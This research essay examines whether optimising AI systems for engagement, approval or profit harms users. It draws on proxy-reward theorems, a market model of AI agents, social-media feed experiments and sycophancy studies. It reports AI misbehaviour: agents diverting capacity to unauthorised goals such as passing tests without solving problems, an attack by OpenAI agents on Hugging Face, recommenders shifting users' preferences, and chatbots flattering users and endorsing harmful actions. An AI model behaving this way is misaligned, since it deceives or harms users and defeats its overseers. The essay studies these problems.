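A hypothetical firm illustrates how the gap in premise 2 can grow. Its engineers divide 10 units of effort between helping users (h), for example with better search, and hooking them (k), for example with clips that play automatically, so h + k = 10. Each user spends 4√h + 6√k minutes a day on the product, and each user's welfare is 5√h − k. The square roots mean that each extra unit of effort achieves less than the one before, and the minus sign means that hooking always lowers the user's welfare.

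| Helping (h) | Hooking (k) | Minutes | Welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 12.6 | 15.8 |
| 9 | 1 | 18.0 | 14.0 |
| 6 | 4 | 21.8 | 8.2 |
| 3.1 | 6.9 | 22.8 | 1.8 |

The first unit of hooking raises minutes by more than 40 per cent and lowers welfare by about 11 per cent. A firm that compares versions by minutes will keep the change, and users may hardly notice what they have lost. To maximise minutes, the firm moves effort from helping to hooking until one more unit of either would add the same number of minutes. Another unit of helping adds about 2/√h minutes and another unit of hooking about 3/√k. These are equal when k is 2.25 times h, which gives k of about 6.9 and h of about 3.1. The last stage of optimisation, from k = 4 to k = 6.9, does the most damage for the least return, since it adds only one minute and lowers each user's welfare by 6.4 units.

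Better AI can widen the gap between how well a firm could serve its users and how well it does, even if the firm's aims stay the same. Suppose AI gives the engineers the equivalent of 20 units of effort, and they again maximise minutes of use. Use rises to 32.2 minutes and welfare falls to −1.4. If zero stands for life without the product, users would now be better off without it. If the firm had used all 20 units to help them, their welfare would have been 22.4. The gap has grown from 14.0 to 23.8.

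Competition could prevent much of this harm. If a rival offered welfare of 10, and users could recognise the better product and switch freely, the firm would have to reduce hooking to about 3.1 units. It would still get 21.1 minutes from each user, only 1.7 below its maximum. The worst outcome therefore depends on users who cannot judge the product, cannot resist it or cannot leave.

The formulas in the example assume that minutes and welfare conflict. If hooking users added no minutes, or drove them away at once, the firm would have no reason to do it. Only evidence about real products, such as social media feeds, can show whether companies face a similar conflict.

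### When an incomplete measure leads to ruin

Some researchers have looked for general conditions under which pursuing a proxy does harm. Economists study a similar problem in contracts, which can never cover every case. In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018) compare writing a reward for an AI system to drafting such a contract. They call a system misaligned whenever it acts on a reward that differs from the true welfare of the people concerned.

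Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove a result about such rewards for a machine whose score covers only some of the attributes of the world that a person cares about. In their illustration, the designer of a recommender system cares about the sum of four amounts: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The designer includes only revenue and quality in the score, because well-being is extremely hard to measure and diversity is costly to measure. To represent users' limited attention, they require the squares of the four amounts to add up to no more than 100.

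Suppose the amounts start at 2, 4, 6.3 and 6.3, a total of 18.6. The highest possible total is 20, with all four at 5. As the system raises revenue and quality at the expense of the other two, the total can at first climb towards 20. But the score keeps rising after the total starts to fall, until revenue and quality are each 7.1 and diversity and well-being are zero. The total is then 14.1, lower than at the start.

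The theorem is more drastic than this illustration. It gives conditions under which the machine eventually pushes the person's welfare below any level one cares to name:

- The person always prefers more of every attribute, and the score leaves out at least one.
- The attributes compete for limited resources.
- A large enough change in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or bad.
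- At least one omitted attribute can fall far enough to bring welfare below the chosen level.
- The machine continues until it reaches the highest possible score or, if the score has no upper limit, raises it indefinitely. Nobody changes the score in the meantime.

Formally, the third condition requires that, for every level of welfare, the set of feasible states at or above that level is compact, meaning closed and bounded. The usual reason it would hold is diminishing returns. As an attribute grows, each further unit of resources spent on it adds less to the person's welfare, and eventually almost nothing.

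We can see why the theorem is true by starting with the highest-scoring state among all feasible states where welfare is at least some level u. From there, the machine can raise the score by slightly reducing an omitted attribute and using the freed resources for something in the score. The state with the highest possible score must therefore have welfare below u, and a machine that reaches that state leaves the person there. This holds for any u, so maximizing the score guarantees no minimum level of welfare.

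The recommender example cannot produce such an unlimited loss. Because amounts are squared, a very negative amount of well-being uses as much of the limit as an equally large positive one, so the system gains nothing by pushing well-being below zero. The loss can be unlimited only if an attribute can keep falling and keep freeing resources as it falls. Many real harms have a maximum. The student, for example, cannot lose more than all of her sleep, though she would be seriously harmed long before that.

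The result also fails if the machine can hold every omitted attribute steady, because any gain in a suitably built score is then a gain for the person. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell admit that this would be difficult, since the machine would have to protect many things that nobody had listed. The person can also avoid the result by changing the score in time. This works if the machine wastes no resources, moves slowly compared with human reactions, and always uses a score made up of the attributes that matter most at that moment. Each small step then improves her welfare, and she can change the score or switch the machine off before the gains run out. In their model, combining the two methods leads to the best possible state. A machine that stops optimising early may also do little harm, and *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) lists their paper among several that discuss limits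 on optimisation as a safeguard.

Adding more things to the score can fail too. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends (2025)* analyses a score that gives a large reward for the final goal and a small one for a useful intermediate step. If reaching the goal means a long wait before the next chance, the system can get a higher average score by staying at the intermediate step forever. Similarly, a language app that scored completed lessons as well as fluency might keep its learners busy with lessons.

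Companies often revise their measures, so Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem does not predict that they will ruin their users. But revision rescues the designer in the model because she cares about everything the score omits. A company that needs revenue will quickly correct a measure that loses it money, and has less reason to correct one that makes users lose sleep. The theorem concerns a score that works against its designer's own goals, which is a problem of direct alignment. Applying it to premise 2 requires the further assumption that the designer's goals omit part of the users' welfare.

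### Prices as a restraint on AI agents

In *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026), Gabor Pinter, an economist at the Bank for International Settlements, asks whether market prices might restrain misaligned AI. His model too is about direct alignment, because the problem comes from agents that diverge from their owners. The owners want profit from useful work, but the agents also pursue something else.

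In the model, each firm gives an AI agent a fixed computing capacity, A. The agent uses an amount a for useful work and diverts the rest, b, to an unauthorised task, such as passing a performance test without solving the problem the test was meant to measure. The firm then hires workers. The agent maximises m × profit + ψ log(1 + b/b₀), where the second term is its proxy score. The number ψ sets the weight of that score, b₀ sets how quickly the gains from further diversion shrink, and m is the fraction of profit people expect to keep after allowing for a possible disaster that hits all firms.

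An agent that diverts some of its capacity will stop where one more unit is worth the same in either use. This is its first-order condition:

m × (extra profit from one more unit of useful capacity) = ψ/(b₀ + b)

Price discipline works through the left side. When all agents divert more, firms have less useful AI and want fewer workers at the current wage. The number of workers is fixed, so the wage falls until everyone has a job. With useful AI scarcer and labour cheaper, each remaining unit of useful capacity is more profitable, which gives the agents a stronger reason to return to useful work. In Pinter's main numerical example, halving the useful capacity raises the value of one more unit by about 74 per cent.

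Shared risk counteracts this. The probability of a common disaster is 1 − e^(−ξX), where X is the total amount diverted and ξ sets how fast the danger grows. Pinter has in mind incidents like the July 2026 attack by OpenAI's agents on the AI company Hugging Face, which harmed a firm other than the agents' owner. A disaster destroys income but doesn't reduce the agents' proxy scores, so more diversion lowers m, which makes useful work less attractive and leads to still more diversion. This feedback would disappear if a disaster reduced the proxy score in the same proportion as profit.

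The two forces can produce several equilibria, meaning levels of diversion at which the agents' expectations prove correct. With capacity set at 1, Pinter's example has three, at diversion of about 0.03, 0.35 and 0.87. At 0.03, the chance of disaster is about 14 per cent and m is 0.86. One more unit of useful capacity would add 0.205 to profit, so the left side of the condition is 0.86 × 0.205 and the right side is 0.023/0.13, both about 0.177. At 0.87, disaster is almost certain and people expect to keep about 2 per cent of profits, so useful work brings the agents very little even though it is scarce. The middle equilibrium is unstable because a small error in expectations grows with each revision. The same agents can therefore mostly work or mostly divert, depending on what they expect of one another. The example shows only that this is possible, since it assumes a disaster that destroys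 99 per cent of output.

Pinter then lets owners choose how much capacity to install. Each owner foresees what her own agent will do but treats wages and the shared risk as fixed. When all owners expand together, wages rise, useful work becomes less profitable and agents divert more capacity. That raises the risk, which further weakens the agents' incentive to do useful work and makes people more likely to suffer the loss. Pinter proves that these effects lead to overinvestment in a one-sector economy if agents divert some capacity and the risk feedback is not too strong. In his illustration, the last unit of capacity costs society 0.200 and brings it 0.141, and the best level of capacity is 14 per cent below the market level.

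With two sectors, the market can also invest too little. For example, one sector might make software and another devices, with both needed for the final product. If device makers install more AI, devices become plentiful and software relatively scarce. The price of software rises, and agents in the software sector move capacity back into useful work. In a numerical example, agents in the first sector divert about 61 per cent of their capacity and agents in the second divert 0.25 per cent. Expanding the second sector slightly lowers total diversion and raises welfare. A government charge on capacity therefore does harm in the second sector, though it helps in the first. The market does not underinvest in this way when buyers can easily substitute one good for the other.

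Pinter got his most reassuring numbers by asking four language models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, to suggest plausible values for an imagined population of 10,000 software firms. He collected three sets of answers from each. All twelve central estimates gave a single equilibrium, with diversion between 1.0 and 6.6 per cent of capacity and a chance of disaster between 0.1 and 1.3 per cent. Pinter points out that diversion is low largely because the models assumed it would be low without shared risk. In two of their 36 scenarios, the chance of disaster was about 68 and 83 per cent. None of these figures measures what AI agents do in real firms, and Pinter calls the exercise exploratory.

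Price discipline works because diversion costs the owner money. It offers little reassurance about premise 2, because a feed that keeps a student awake makes money for its owner. Pinter's point about shared risk applies better, since investors who take a common danger as given will tend to build too much, whether the danger comes from agents that defy their owners or from products that do what their owners want.

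### Profit as a signal of value

Defenders of the profit motive can reply that the argument so far focuses on exceptions. In *Why AI Will Save the World*, Andreessen (2023) presents greed as the reason AI will benefit everyone. He argues that a technology's owner earns the most by selling it to the largest possible market, the whole world, so companies cut prices until everyone can afford it. His examples include Tesla, which used the proceeds from an expensive sports car to develop cheaper models, and the chatbots that Microsoft and Google already offered for free in 2023. He concludes that customers "capture most of the generated value".

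Andreessen was answering the fear that AI would make inequality worse, but his reasoning is also relevant to premise 2. Suppose a woman is willing to pay up to $60 a month for an AI assistant but pays only $20. She gains $40, and if the company's costs are $15, it gains $5. The company's profit shows that she values the product at more than it costs to make, and that profit is small compared with her gain. If a rival offers her something better, the company has to improve its product or lose her as a customer.

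According to the defence, it is also arrogant for an outsider to say that people would be better off without a product they choose every day, because this claims to understand their lives better than they do. A formula determined what was good for users in the example of the invented firm, but nobody has such a formula for real people. Critics of popular entertainment have often mistaken their own tastes for other people's welfare.

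This reply is sound when people pay for a product themselves, can judge it and can stop buying it. Lasting profit is then strong evidence that the product benefits them. These conditions hold for many sales to businesses and probably for many subscriptions. Greed alone therefore can't support premise 2, because greedy companies serve their customers under these conditions.

The evidence is weaker when the conditions are not met. Using a free product shows only that the user prefers the next minute of it to whatever else he might be doing, and the product's income measures what his attention is worth to advertisers. A sale is not evidence about its effects on people outside it, such as the tenant whom the landlord's tool rejected. Steady demand does not rule out serious harm to buyers, as the long success of cigarettes shows. Andreessen assumes that AI companies "have to function in a free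 market", and he fears that their chief executives will seek regulation to protect their companies from competitors. He grants that many new technologies have led to bad outcomes. As an investor, he has a financial interest in the industry he defends, which is a reason to check his argument but not to dismiss it.

Purchases are least reliable as evidence of benefit when a product changes what its buyers want. A purchase is evidence because the buyer judges the product against wants she already had. If months of use have altered those wants to suit the product, her satisfaction is no longer an independent check. The retired man would renew his assistant without hesitation, and his renewal would look the same in the company's accounts as one from a customer the assistant had served well.

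## What recommendation algorithms do to the people who use them

Recommender systems choose much of what billions of people see on social media. Twitter, now X, showed posts in chronological order until 2016, when it began ranking them by algorithm. Researchers have since had years to compare the two kinds of feed and test premises 2 and 3 on real users.

Russell claims that a system rewarded for clicks could gain by making its users more predictable, and a simple case shows why. Suppose a woman clicks on half of the posts she sees, whatever they are about, so the system cannot get more clicks by choosing different posts. If she came to care about a single cause and clicked on nine in ten posts that supported it, the system could nearly double its clicks by showing her those posts. This incentive to change her does not mean that any real system has learned to do so.

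### Why it matters how far ahead a system plans

Suppose a man clicks on 30 per cent of the calm articles in his news feed and 20 per cent of the angry ones. Each angry article he sees raises his chance of clicking on the next angry one by five percentage points, up to a ceiling of 60 per cent. A system trained to get only the next click will always show him calm articles, and will get about 30 clicks from 100 of them. A system trained to get as many clicks as possible over 100 articles will show him angry ones from the start. On average, it will get 0.15 fewer clicks from the first two articles than calm ones would have, the same number from the third, and about 58 clicks in total.

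The short-sighted system would not make this investment, but it can have the same effect by accident. If the man happens to see three angry articles during a tense election week, his chance of clicking on a fourth is 35 per cent, and from then on the system will show him only angry articles. Neither system needs a model of anger to do this. Critch and Russell point out that a system trained by reinforcement learning, in which it learns from rewards by trial and error, can control hidden features of its surroundings without a model of them.

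Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) showed in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* that training a system only for the next click can fail to remove the incentive. They use "auto-induced distributional shift" to mean a change that an algorithm causes in its own inputs, such as a change in its users. They call an incentive to cause such a shift hidden if the system would not learn to act on it, no matter how long it trained.

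To test this, they used a game in which an agent plays against its own previous move. Defecting always earns half a point more in the current round than cooperating, but it lowers the next round's reward by a full point. An agent that always defects gets −0.5 per round, and one that always cooperates gets 0. The researchers trained the agent to maximize only the current round's reward, so it should defect, and with ordinary training it did.

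They then added an outer loop called population-based training, which runs many agents side by side, regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth, and randomly varies the training settings. In large populations the agents often learned to cooperate. Agents that happened to cooperate scored higher when the outer loop compared them, so it copied them, even though the inner training gave no reward for looking ahead. Q-learning, a standard training method, produced unwanted cooperation without any outer loop in three of five runs, with the agent cooperating about 80 to 90 per cent of the time in those runs.

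Companies test feeds before a release and keep whichever brings more users back. These tests also act as an outer loop, which may select a feed that changes its users even if the software itself predicts only the next click.

Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news site on which each article raises readers' interest in similar articles, and readers who dislike what they see visit less often. When training included the outer loop, the site's predictions became accurate sooner, and its readers' interests shifted faster and further. The researchers had built some drift into the simulation, so they showed only that the training method can increase it. As a remedy, they tried moving each learner between copies of its environment, so that it could not benefit from the effects of its own earlier actions. This worked in the game but not on the simulated news site.

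The simulation also offers an alternative to Russell's account. The site's audience usually narrowed to a single type of reader within a few hundred steps because the others left, so a platform can end up with more predictable users without changing anyone's mind.

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022), which Russell co-wrote, simulates how users' preferences change. The simulated users gradually adopt tastes that the feed makes easier to satisfy, and users with certain tastes choose more predictably than others. One recommender maximised engagement at each step, and another maximised it over the long term. The researchers then scored the items users chose in three ways: by users' tastes at the time, by the tastes they had started with, and by the tastes they would have developed if the feed had shown them random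 items.

| Recommender | Score by current tastes | Score by starting tastes | Score by tastes after a random feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximises the next step | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Maximises the long term | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Maximises the long term, with a penalty for changing tastes | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

A company that measures only engagement sees just the first column, where the long-term recommender does best. Judged by its users' original tastes, that recommender was worth nothing. The penalty fixed this but cut engagement by about 30 per cent. Carroll and colleagues call the loss slight, although a company funded by advertising would probably disagree. They also showed that a model trained on simulated users' past choices could predict how a new recommender would shift tastes, so a company could in principle check for such shifts before releasing it. The check requires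 an assumption about how choices reflect tastes, which is hard to get right for real people.

The researchers chose conditions in which the long-term system would act on its incentive, and they wrote that nobody had yet measured how much harmful influence on preferences occurs in practice. Real feeds have also tended to optimize for short-term responses. In April 2023, Twitter's algorithm predicted ten ways a user might respond to a single tweet, such as replying to it or lingering on it for two minutes. But training for long-term engagement was already a growing trend in 2022, with notable work at YouTube and Meta. The field experiments on feeds have recorded what people see, feel and think, but not whether their clicks become easier to predict. They can therefore test the weaker form of premise 3, that a feed changes people, but not Russell's claim that it does so because more predictable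 users generate more clicks.

### Posts that users do not want

Premise 2 implies a gap between what keeps people on a platform and what they would choose on reflection. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, looked for this gap on Twitter in February 2023. They recruited 806 American users and collected two sets of tweets for each: the first ten that the algorithm would have shown, and the ten most recent from accounts the user followed. The users rated the tweets from both sets in random order.

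The researchers give their results in standard deviations, which measure how much answers typically vary. An effect of 0.2 moves the average case from the 50th percentile to about the 58th. The algorithm's tweets expressed more anger than the recent ones (0.47 standard deviations), and its political tweets were more partisan and more hostile to the other side (0.24 each). After reading the algorithm's tweets, users felt angrier (0.27) and thought worse of their political opponents (0.17), but they also felt slightly happier (0.12).

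The study also asked users, for each tweet, whether they wanted to see tweets like it. Overall they slightly preferred the algorithm's selection (0.06), but they liked its political tweets less than those in the time-ordered set (0.18). Twitter's internal tests had found that ranking makes people spend more time on the platform. There is fairly good evidence, therefore, that engagement ranking gives people more of what they say they do not want in political tweets, though not in the feed as a whole.

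It also covers only half of premise 2. Comparing one algorithm with a time-ordered list at one moment can reveal a gap, but not whether the gap widens as the algorithm improves. The participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in general.

Milli and colleagues then tested a feed based on users' stated wishes. From the roughly 20 tweets each person had rated, they kept the ten that the person most wanted to see. These tweets were happier, less angry and less hostile. But nearly all of the drop in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side stayed about as common, and tweets by political opponents became rarer. A feed that gave people what they asked for might therefore suit each of them and still do little for relations between them. However, the researchers had only about 20 tweets per person to choose from, and a platform has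 far more.

### Effects on attitudes

During the 2020 American presidential election, academics working with Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, replaced some users' ranked feeds with chronological ones. This changed how much political content those users saw and made them use the platforms less. According to Milli and colleagues, the academics measured the effects between two weeks and three months after the change began. They found no significant effect on affective polarisation, which is hostility towards supporters of the other party. *Opinion dynamics* (2025), a review of research on how opinions form and spread, describes two related experiments on Meta's platforms. One showed users less content from sources that shared their politics, and the other showed them fewer reshared posts. Neither made users' attitudes less polarised.

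These results count against premise 3, but *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) suggests one reason they could be misleading. The Meta experiment switched the algorithm off for people who had already used it. If the algorithm has a lasting effect when people first use it, switching it off later will change little.

Researchers paid users of X to stay on either the ranked or the chronological feed for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023. Because 24 per cent of the participants were already using the chronological feed, the researchers could study the effect of switching the algorithm on as well as off. People who switched to the ranked feed moved towards conservative positions. For example, 41 per cent of them had a negative view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, compared with 33 per cent of those who stayed on the chronological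 feed. People who switched the other way showed no comparable change. Neither switch affected party loyalty or affective polarisation.

The accounts that people followed help explain the difference. X's algorithm promoted conservative posts and political activists and demoted traditional news outlets. New users of the ranked feed began to follow some of the activists and kept following them after switching the algorithm off, so their chronological feeds still showed posts from accounts that the algorithm had first suggested.

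This is the best evidence that a commercial feed, working as its owner designed it, changes opinions. However, the result comes from about 1,200 people who had all been using a feed that was not the default. People who avoid the ranked feed may respond to it differently from the majority who accept it. The direction of the change also does not match Russell's account very well. He expects users to move towards whichever extreme they are closer to, which should increase hostility between parties, but the experiment found no such increase.

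Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, changed the content of the ranked feed instead of replacing it. They gave American Democrats and Republicans who used X a browser extension that intercepted the feed before it appeared. A language model scored each political post on eight signs of hostility or contempt for democracy, such as support for partisan violence or opposition to cooperation between the parties. Posts that showed at least four of these signs made up about a tenth of the average feed. The extension pushed these posts far down the feed for one group, which reduced exposure to them by 91 per cent. It added more such posts from the reader's own side for another group.

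Participants rated their feelings towards the other party on a scale from 0 degrees (cold) to 100 (warm). A week with fewer hostile posts made them about two degrees warmer, and a week with more made them about two and a half degrees colder. The researchers compare the first effect to undoing three years of growing hostility between American parties, but the true effect of seeing fewer hostile posts could plausibly be anywhere from 0.15 to 4 degrees. The posts also made people angrier and sadder while reading, but the survey after the experiment found no lasting effect on these emotions.

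*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026), a larger and longer experiment, tested five alternative rankings on Facebook, Reddit and X at once, from September 2024 to February 2025. One moved up posts that showed compassion, curiosity or reasoning. A second did the same and also moved down insults and outrage. A third replaced political posts with ones that challenged stereotypes of the two parties, a fourth replaced them with ones likely to interest both sides, and a fifth added news from reliable sources.

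| Experiment | Participants | Length of the change | Change to the feed | Effect on attitudes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gauthier and colleagues | 4,965 on X, in both directions together | About 7 weeks | Algorithm switched on | Views on policy and current events 0.12 standard deviations more conservative |
| Gauthier and colleagues | As above | About 7 weeks | Algorithm switched off | No significant effect |
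| Piccardi and colleagues | 727 on X | 7 days | Hostile posts pushed down | 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party |
| Piccardi and colleagues | 529 on X | 7 days | Hostile posts added | 2.5 degrees colder towards the other party |
| Stray and colleagues | 9,386 on three platforms | Up to 6 months | Five rankings that favour constructive posts | Gap between feelings for the two parties 1.5 degrees smaller |

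Together, the five rankings reduced a broader index of affective polarisation by only 0.027 standard deviations. Stray and colleagues had named ten outcomes in advance, and ten independent tests at the usual 5 per cent level would produce at least one false positive about 40 per cent of the time even if the rankings changed nothing. A single small effect is therefore weak evidence, but this one is more credible because Piccardi and colleagues found an effect in the same direction with a different method. The new rankings had no detectable effect on well-being, knowledge of the news or support for partisan violence.

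The experiments' results are more consistent than they first appear. Seeing fewer hostile posts makes people slightly less hostile, so the mechanism behind premise 3 is real. But X's ranked feed differs from a chronological one in many ways, which together have no measurable effect on hostility but do affect opinions on current issues. The evidence that feeds can change some attitudes is now moderately strong, but the measured changes are small, and nobody has shown that they add up over years of use.

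### What a less hostile feed costs the company

The experiments did not show the large drop in use that a better feed should cause if engagement and users' interests conflict sharply. Piccardi and colleagues found no significant change in visits, reshares, likes or time spent on X, although the rates of resharing and liking moved in the direction expected under premise 2. In the six-month experiment, active use fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 minutes on Reddit, but rose by 0.32 minutes on X. For comparison, participants in the one-week experiment had X open in front of them for an average of about 44 minutes a day.

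A ranked feed does not always produce more engagement than a chronological one. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) uses records of who reshared whose posts to simulate a switch to a chronological feed. In about a third of the months, the simulated switch increased engagement.

In the hypothetical firm that divided its effort between helping and hooking users, the last stage of optimisation added one minute of use and did the most damage. Real platforms may also lose little by giving up their most harmful posts, but it is less clear what users would gain. Participants in the six-month experiment reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, although their hostility fell. Reading fewer insults and more civic-minded posts may improve relations between parties without being more enjoyable.

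A company has no reason to make an improvement just because it is cheap. Less hostility between voters benefits the whole country, including people who never open the app, but none of that benefit adds to the platform's revenue. Premise 2 still holds here in a milder form, in which companies neglect a cheap improvement because nobody pays them for it.

### Harm to society as a whole

A platform affects its users through more than the order of posts. In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues paid people to deactivate Facebook for the four weeks before the 2018 American midterm elections. Compared with people who kept their accounts, those who left reported slightly higher well-being, by about 0.09 standard deviations, and held less polarised views on policy, but they knew less about the news. They kept using Facebook less after the payments ended, which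 suggests that some of their earlier use was habit.

In that experiment each person left while most of their friends stayed. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, asked what users would prefer if everyone could leave together. Suppose everyone uses a certain app, including a student who is $5 worse off than if it did not exist, because it takes time from her evenings. If she alone quit, she would be $30 worse off than if it did not exist, because she would miss plans and jokes. She would therefore demand $25 to quit alone. Economists would ordinarily count that $25 as the app's benefit to her, even though she would pay $5 for the app not to exist.

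The researchers ran experiments with college students, with real money at stake, to test whether TikTok and Instagram work like this. On the standard measure, which assumes other people keep using the apps, both apps benefited the students. When the researchers also counted the harm to people who do not use the apps, both did more harm than good. They call such a product a market trap, because its active users would prefer it not to exist. In an earlier version of the paper, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2023) compare such products to luxury goods, where people who do not buy may lose status.

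The result is direct evidence against the defence that people's choices prove a product is good for them. Each student chooses sensibly, but together they arrive at an outcome they like less than having no app at all. The result is also some of the best evidence for harm beyond the individual user, though it comes from college students, whose social lives may depend on these apps more than other people's do. It is limited evidence about algorithms, because a platform that showed every post in chronological order could trap its users in the same way if all their friends were on it.

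Gauthier and colleagues think there is substantial, rigorous evidence that internet access and social media have important negative effects. That judgement is also about whole services. The evidence that engagement ranking in particular harms society is much weaker, because almost every experiment on ranking has changed the feeds of scattered individuals.

### What experiments on individuals can miss

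If ranked feeds give angry posts more readers, a politician has a reason to write angrily. She writes one post for all her followers, so the angry post reaches people on every kind of feed. Changing the feeds of a few thousand volunteers gives her no reason to write less angrily. Suppose ranking has raised everyone's hostility by ten degrees, nine through what people write and one through the order in which each person sees it. An experiment that reorders individual feeds would measure only the one degree. Milli and colleagues note that the Meta experiments did not cover effects of this kind. Stray and colleagues expect that their rankings would reduce polarisation further if a platform adopted them for everyone, partly because the people who write posts would adapt.

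The chronological feed is also an imperfect baseline, because years of recommendations have shaped whom people follow. Comparing it with the ranked feed misses any effect the algorithm has already had on both. Some attitudes may also change too slowly to show up in an experiment of a few weeks. The University of St. Gallen, where one of the X experiment's researchers works, suggests this as a reason why opinions on current issues changed and party loyalty did not.

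Averages can also hide harm to a small share of users. If a feed lowered the well-being of one user in 200 by two standard deviations, the average would fall by 0.01 standard deviations. That is less than half the size of the effect on polarisation that was only just detectable among more than 9,000 people.

Even so, a null result is not evidence of hidden harm. Effects on a whole society can also be smaller than experiments on individuals suggest. If every platform demoted hostile posts, the people who enjoy them might look for them elsewhere. Later studies cited by Milli and colleagues found that viewers of extreme YouTube channels often arrived through subscriptions and links from other sites, although many observers had believed that YouTube's recommendations led them there step by step. An effect measured after one week may also fade as people get used to the new feed, so multiplying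 it by 52 does not give the effect of a year.

Researchers could learn more by changing the feeds of whole schools or towns and comparing them with others, since friends and local politicians would then adapt together. National trends are a poor substitute because too many other things change at the same time, but they can show whether hostility was growing before ranking began. Stray and colleagues use an estimate that the gap between Americans' feelings for their own party and for the other has grown by an average of 0.6 degrees a year over the past few decades. Much of that growth came before Twitter began ranking posts, so engagement ranking may have added to the hostility but cannot have started it.

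## What happens when language models are optimised for sales, approval or use

A chatbot writes a new reply for each reader and can draw on what she has just said about her marriage or her job, whereas a social media feed can only choose among existing posts. If companies train chatbots on signals of commercial success, the gap in premise 2 and the influence in premise 3 could both be larger than on social media. Companies publish little about their reward signals, so much of the evidence for premise 1 comes from their own statements.

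### What companies train on

A company that runs a chatbot has good reason to train it on users' reactions. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) points out that thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings are free, while paid raters are expensive. Training on those ratings can also bring people back more often and help the company adapt replies to individual users. Researchers at Chai, which runs a companion app (a service that offers an artificial friend or partner), reported in 2023 that they had trained a reward model on signs of engagement and used it to choose the chatbots' replies.

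General-purpose assistants learn from a mixture of signals, and human feedback is still central, according to *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026).

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and began to withdraw it three days later because the new version flattered users and endorsed bad ideas. The company said it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this, together with other changes, had weakened the main reward signal, which had kept flattery in check. Before the release, a small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers had said the model felt slightly off, but the company went ahead because its measurements looked good.

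The episode is strong evidence for part of premise 1. OpenAI used customers' ratings in the reward, and a test on customers supported the release. But the ratings were a proxy for satisfaction rather than revenue, and OpenAI's quick reversal suggests that flattery this obvious was also bad for business.

Advertising could add to the pressure, though even at the rate OpenAI reached on Cyber Monday, it would bring in only about 6 per cent of the company's revenue. When OpenAI announced its first advertisements, it promised that they would not influence ChatGPT's answers and said it did not optimise for time spent in the product. Researchers could test the promise by comparing the answers of users who see advertisements with those of users who do not. The claim about time spent is harder to check from outside, because only the company knows which measures it uses to decide on releases. Soon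 after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic said it would keep Claude free of advertising.

Businesses that build on another company's model can also train it for their own ends. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, used OpenAI's fine-tuning service, which lets customers train a model further on their own data. The service rejected their election task as unsafe but let them train a model to sell products and to attract likes on social media.

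Premise 1 is therefore well supported if "commercial success" includes users' approval, which companies value because it helps them keep customers. There is no comparable public evidence that a leading company trains its main assistant directly on revenue.

### How a slight preference becomes a strong habit

Sycophancy is a language model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user even when this makes its answers less accurate. Training a model on raters' approval can produce sycophancy even if the raters like flattery only slightly more than honesty.

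If raters choose an agreeable answer over an honest one 55 per cent of the time, the agreeable answer leads by ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.2 points, in the reward model described earlier. At the highest possible score, training multiplies the model's original odds of giving the agreeable answer by e^(0.2/β), where β is the strength of the penalty on drifting from its earlier behaviour. A model that used to give the two answers equally often will now give the agreeable one about 88 per cent of the time, rather than 55, if β is 0.1, and about 98 per cent of the time if the penalty is weaker, at β = 0.05.

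The raters' tastes are the same in both cases, so the calculation illustrates how stronger optimisation can widen the gap in premise 2. The widening depends on raters tending to prefer flattery. If a company's raters marked flattery down, optimisation would remove it by the same arithmetic.

*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) measured how often 11 widely used models endorse what a user has done. One test used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they behaved badly. The forum had judged all of these posters to be in the wrong, but on average the models said the poster was not at fault in 51 per cent of cases. The models also endorsed 47 per cent of a separate set of actions that involved things like deception, irresponsibility or self-harm, counting only replies that took a clear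 position. A Reddit vote does not establish who was really at fault, and it reflects mostly American norms, but a model that sides with the poster in about half of such cases is still not much use as a judge of quarrels.

The researchers then tested how such replies affect people. In one experiment, 804 participants read about a conflict and imagined themselves in it. In the other, 800 participants discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot over eight rounds. The researchers set up the chatbot either to endorse the user's conduct about as often as commercial models do, or not to. Participants answered on scales from 1 to 7.

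| Outcome, flattering AI compared with the other AI | Imagined conflict | Participant's own conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Belief that one was in the right | 2.04 points higher | 1.04 points higher |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | 1.45 points lower | 0.49 points lower |
| Rated quality of the replies | 9 per cent higher | 9 per cent higher |

Participants also trusted the flattering AI more and were more willing to use it again. This is close to a direct test of premises 2 and 3 together, because people preferred the version that did more harm to their judgement. The effect hardly changed when the researchers accounted for personality, demographics and attitudes to AI, so it does not seem to depend on a few gullible people. A possible reason for the effect is that the flattering AI mentioned the other person in the quarrel less often.

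Cheng and colleagues (2026) later published a version in *Science* with three experiments and 2,405 participants. They again report that a single conversation reduced people's willingness to take responsibility and make amends.

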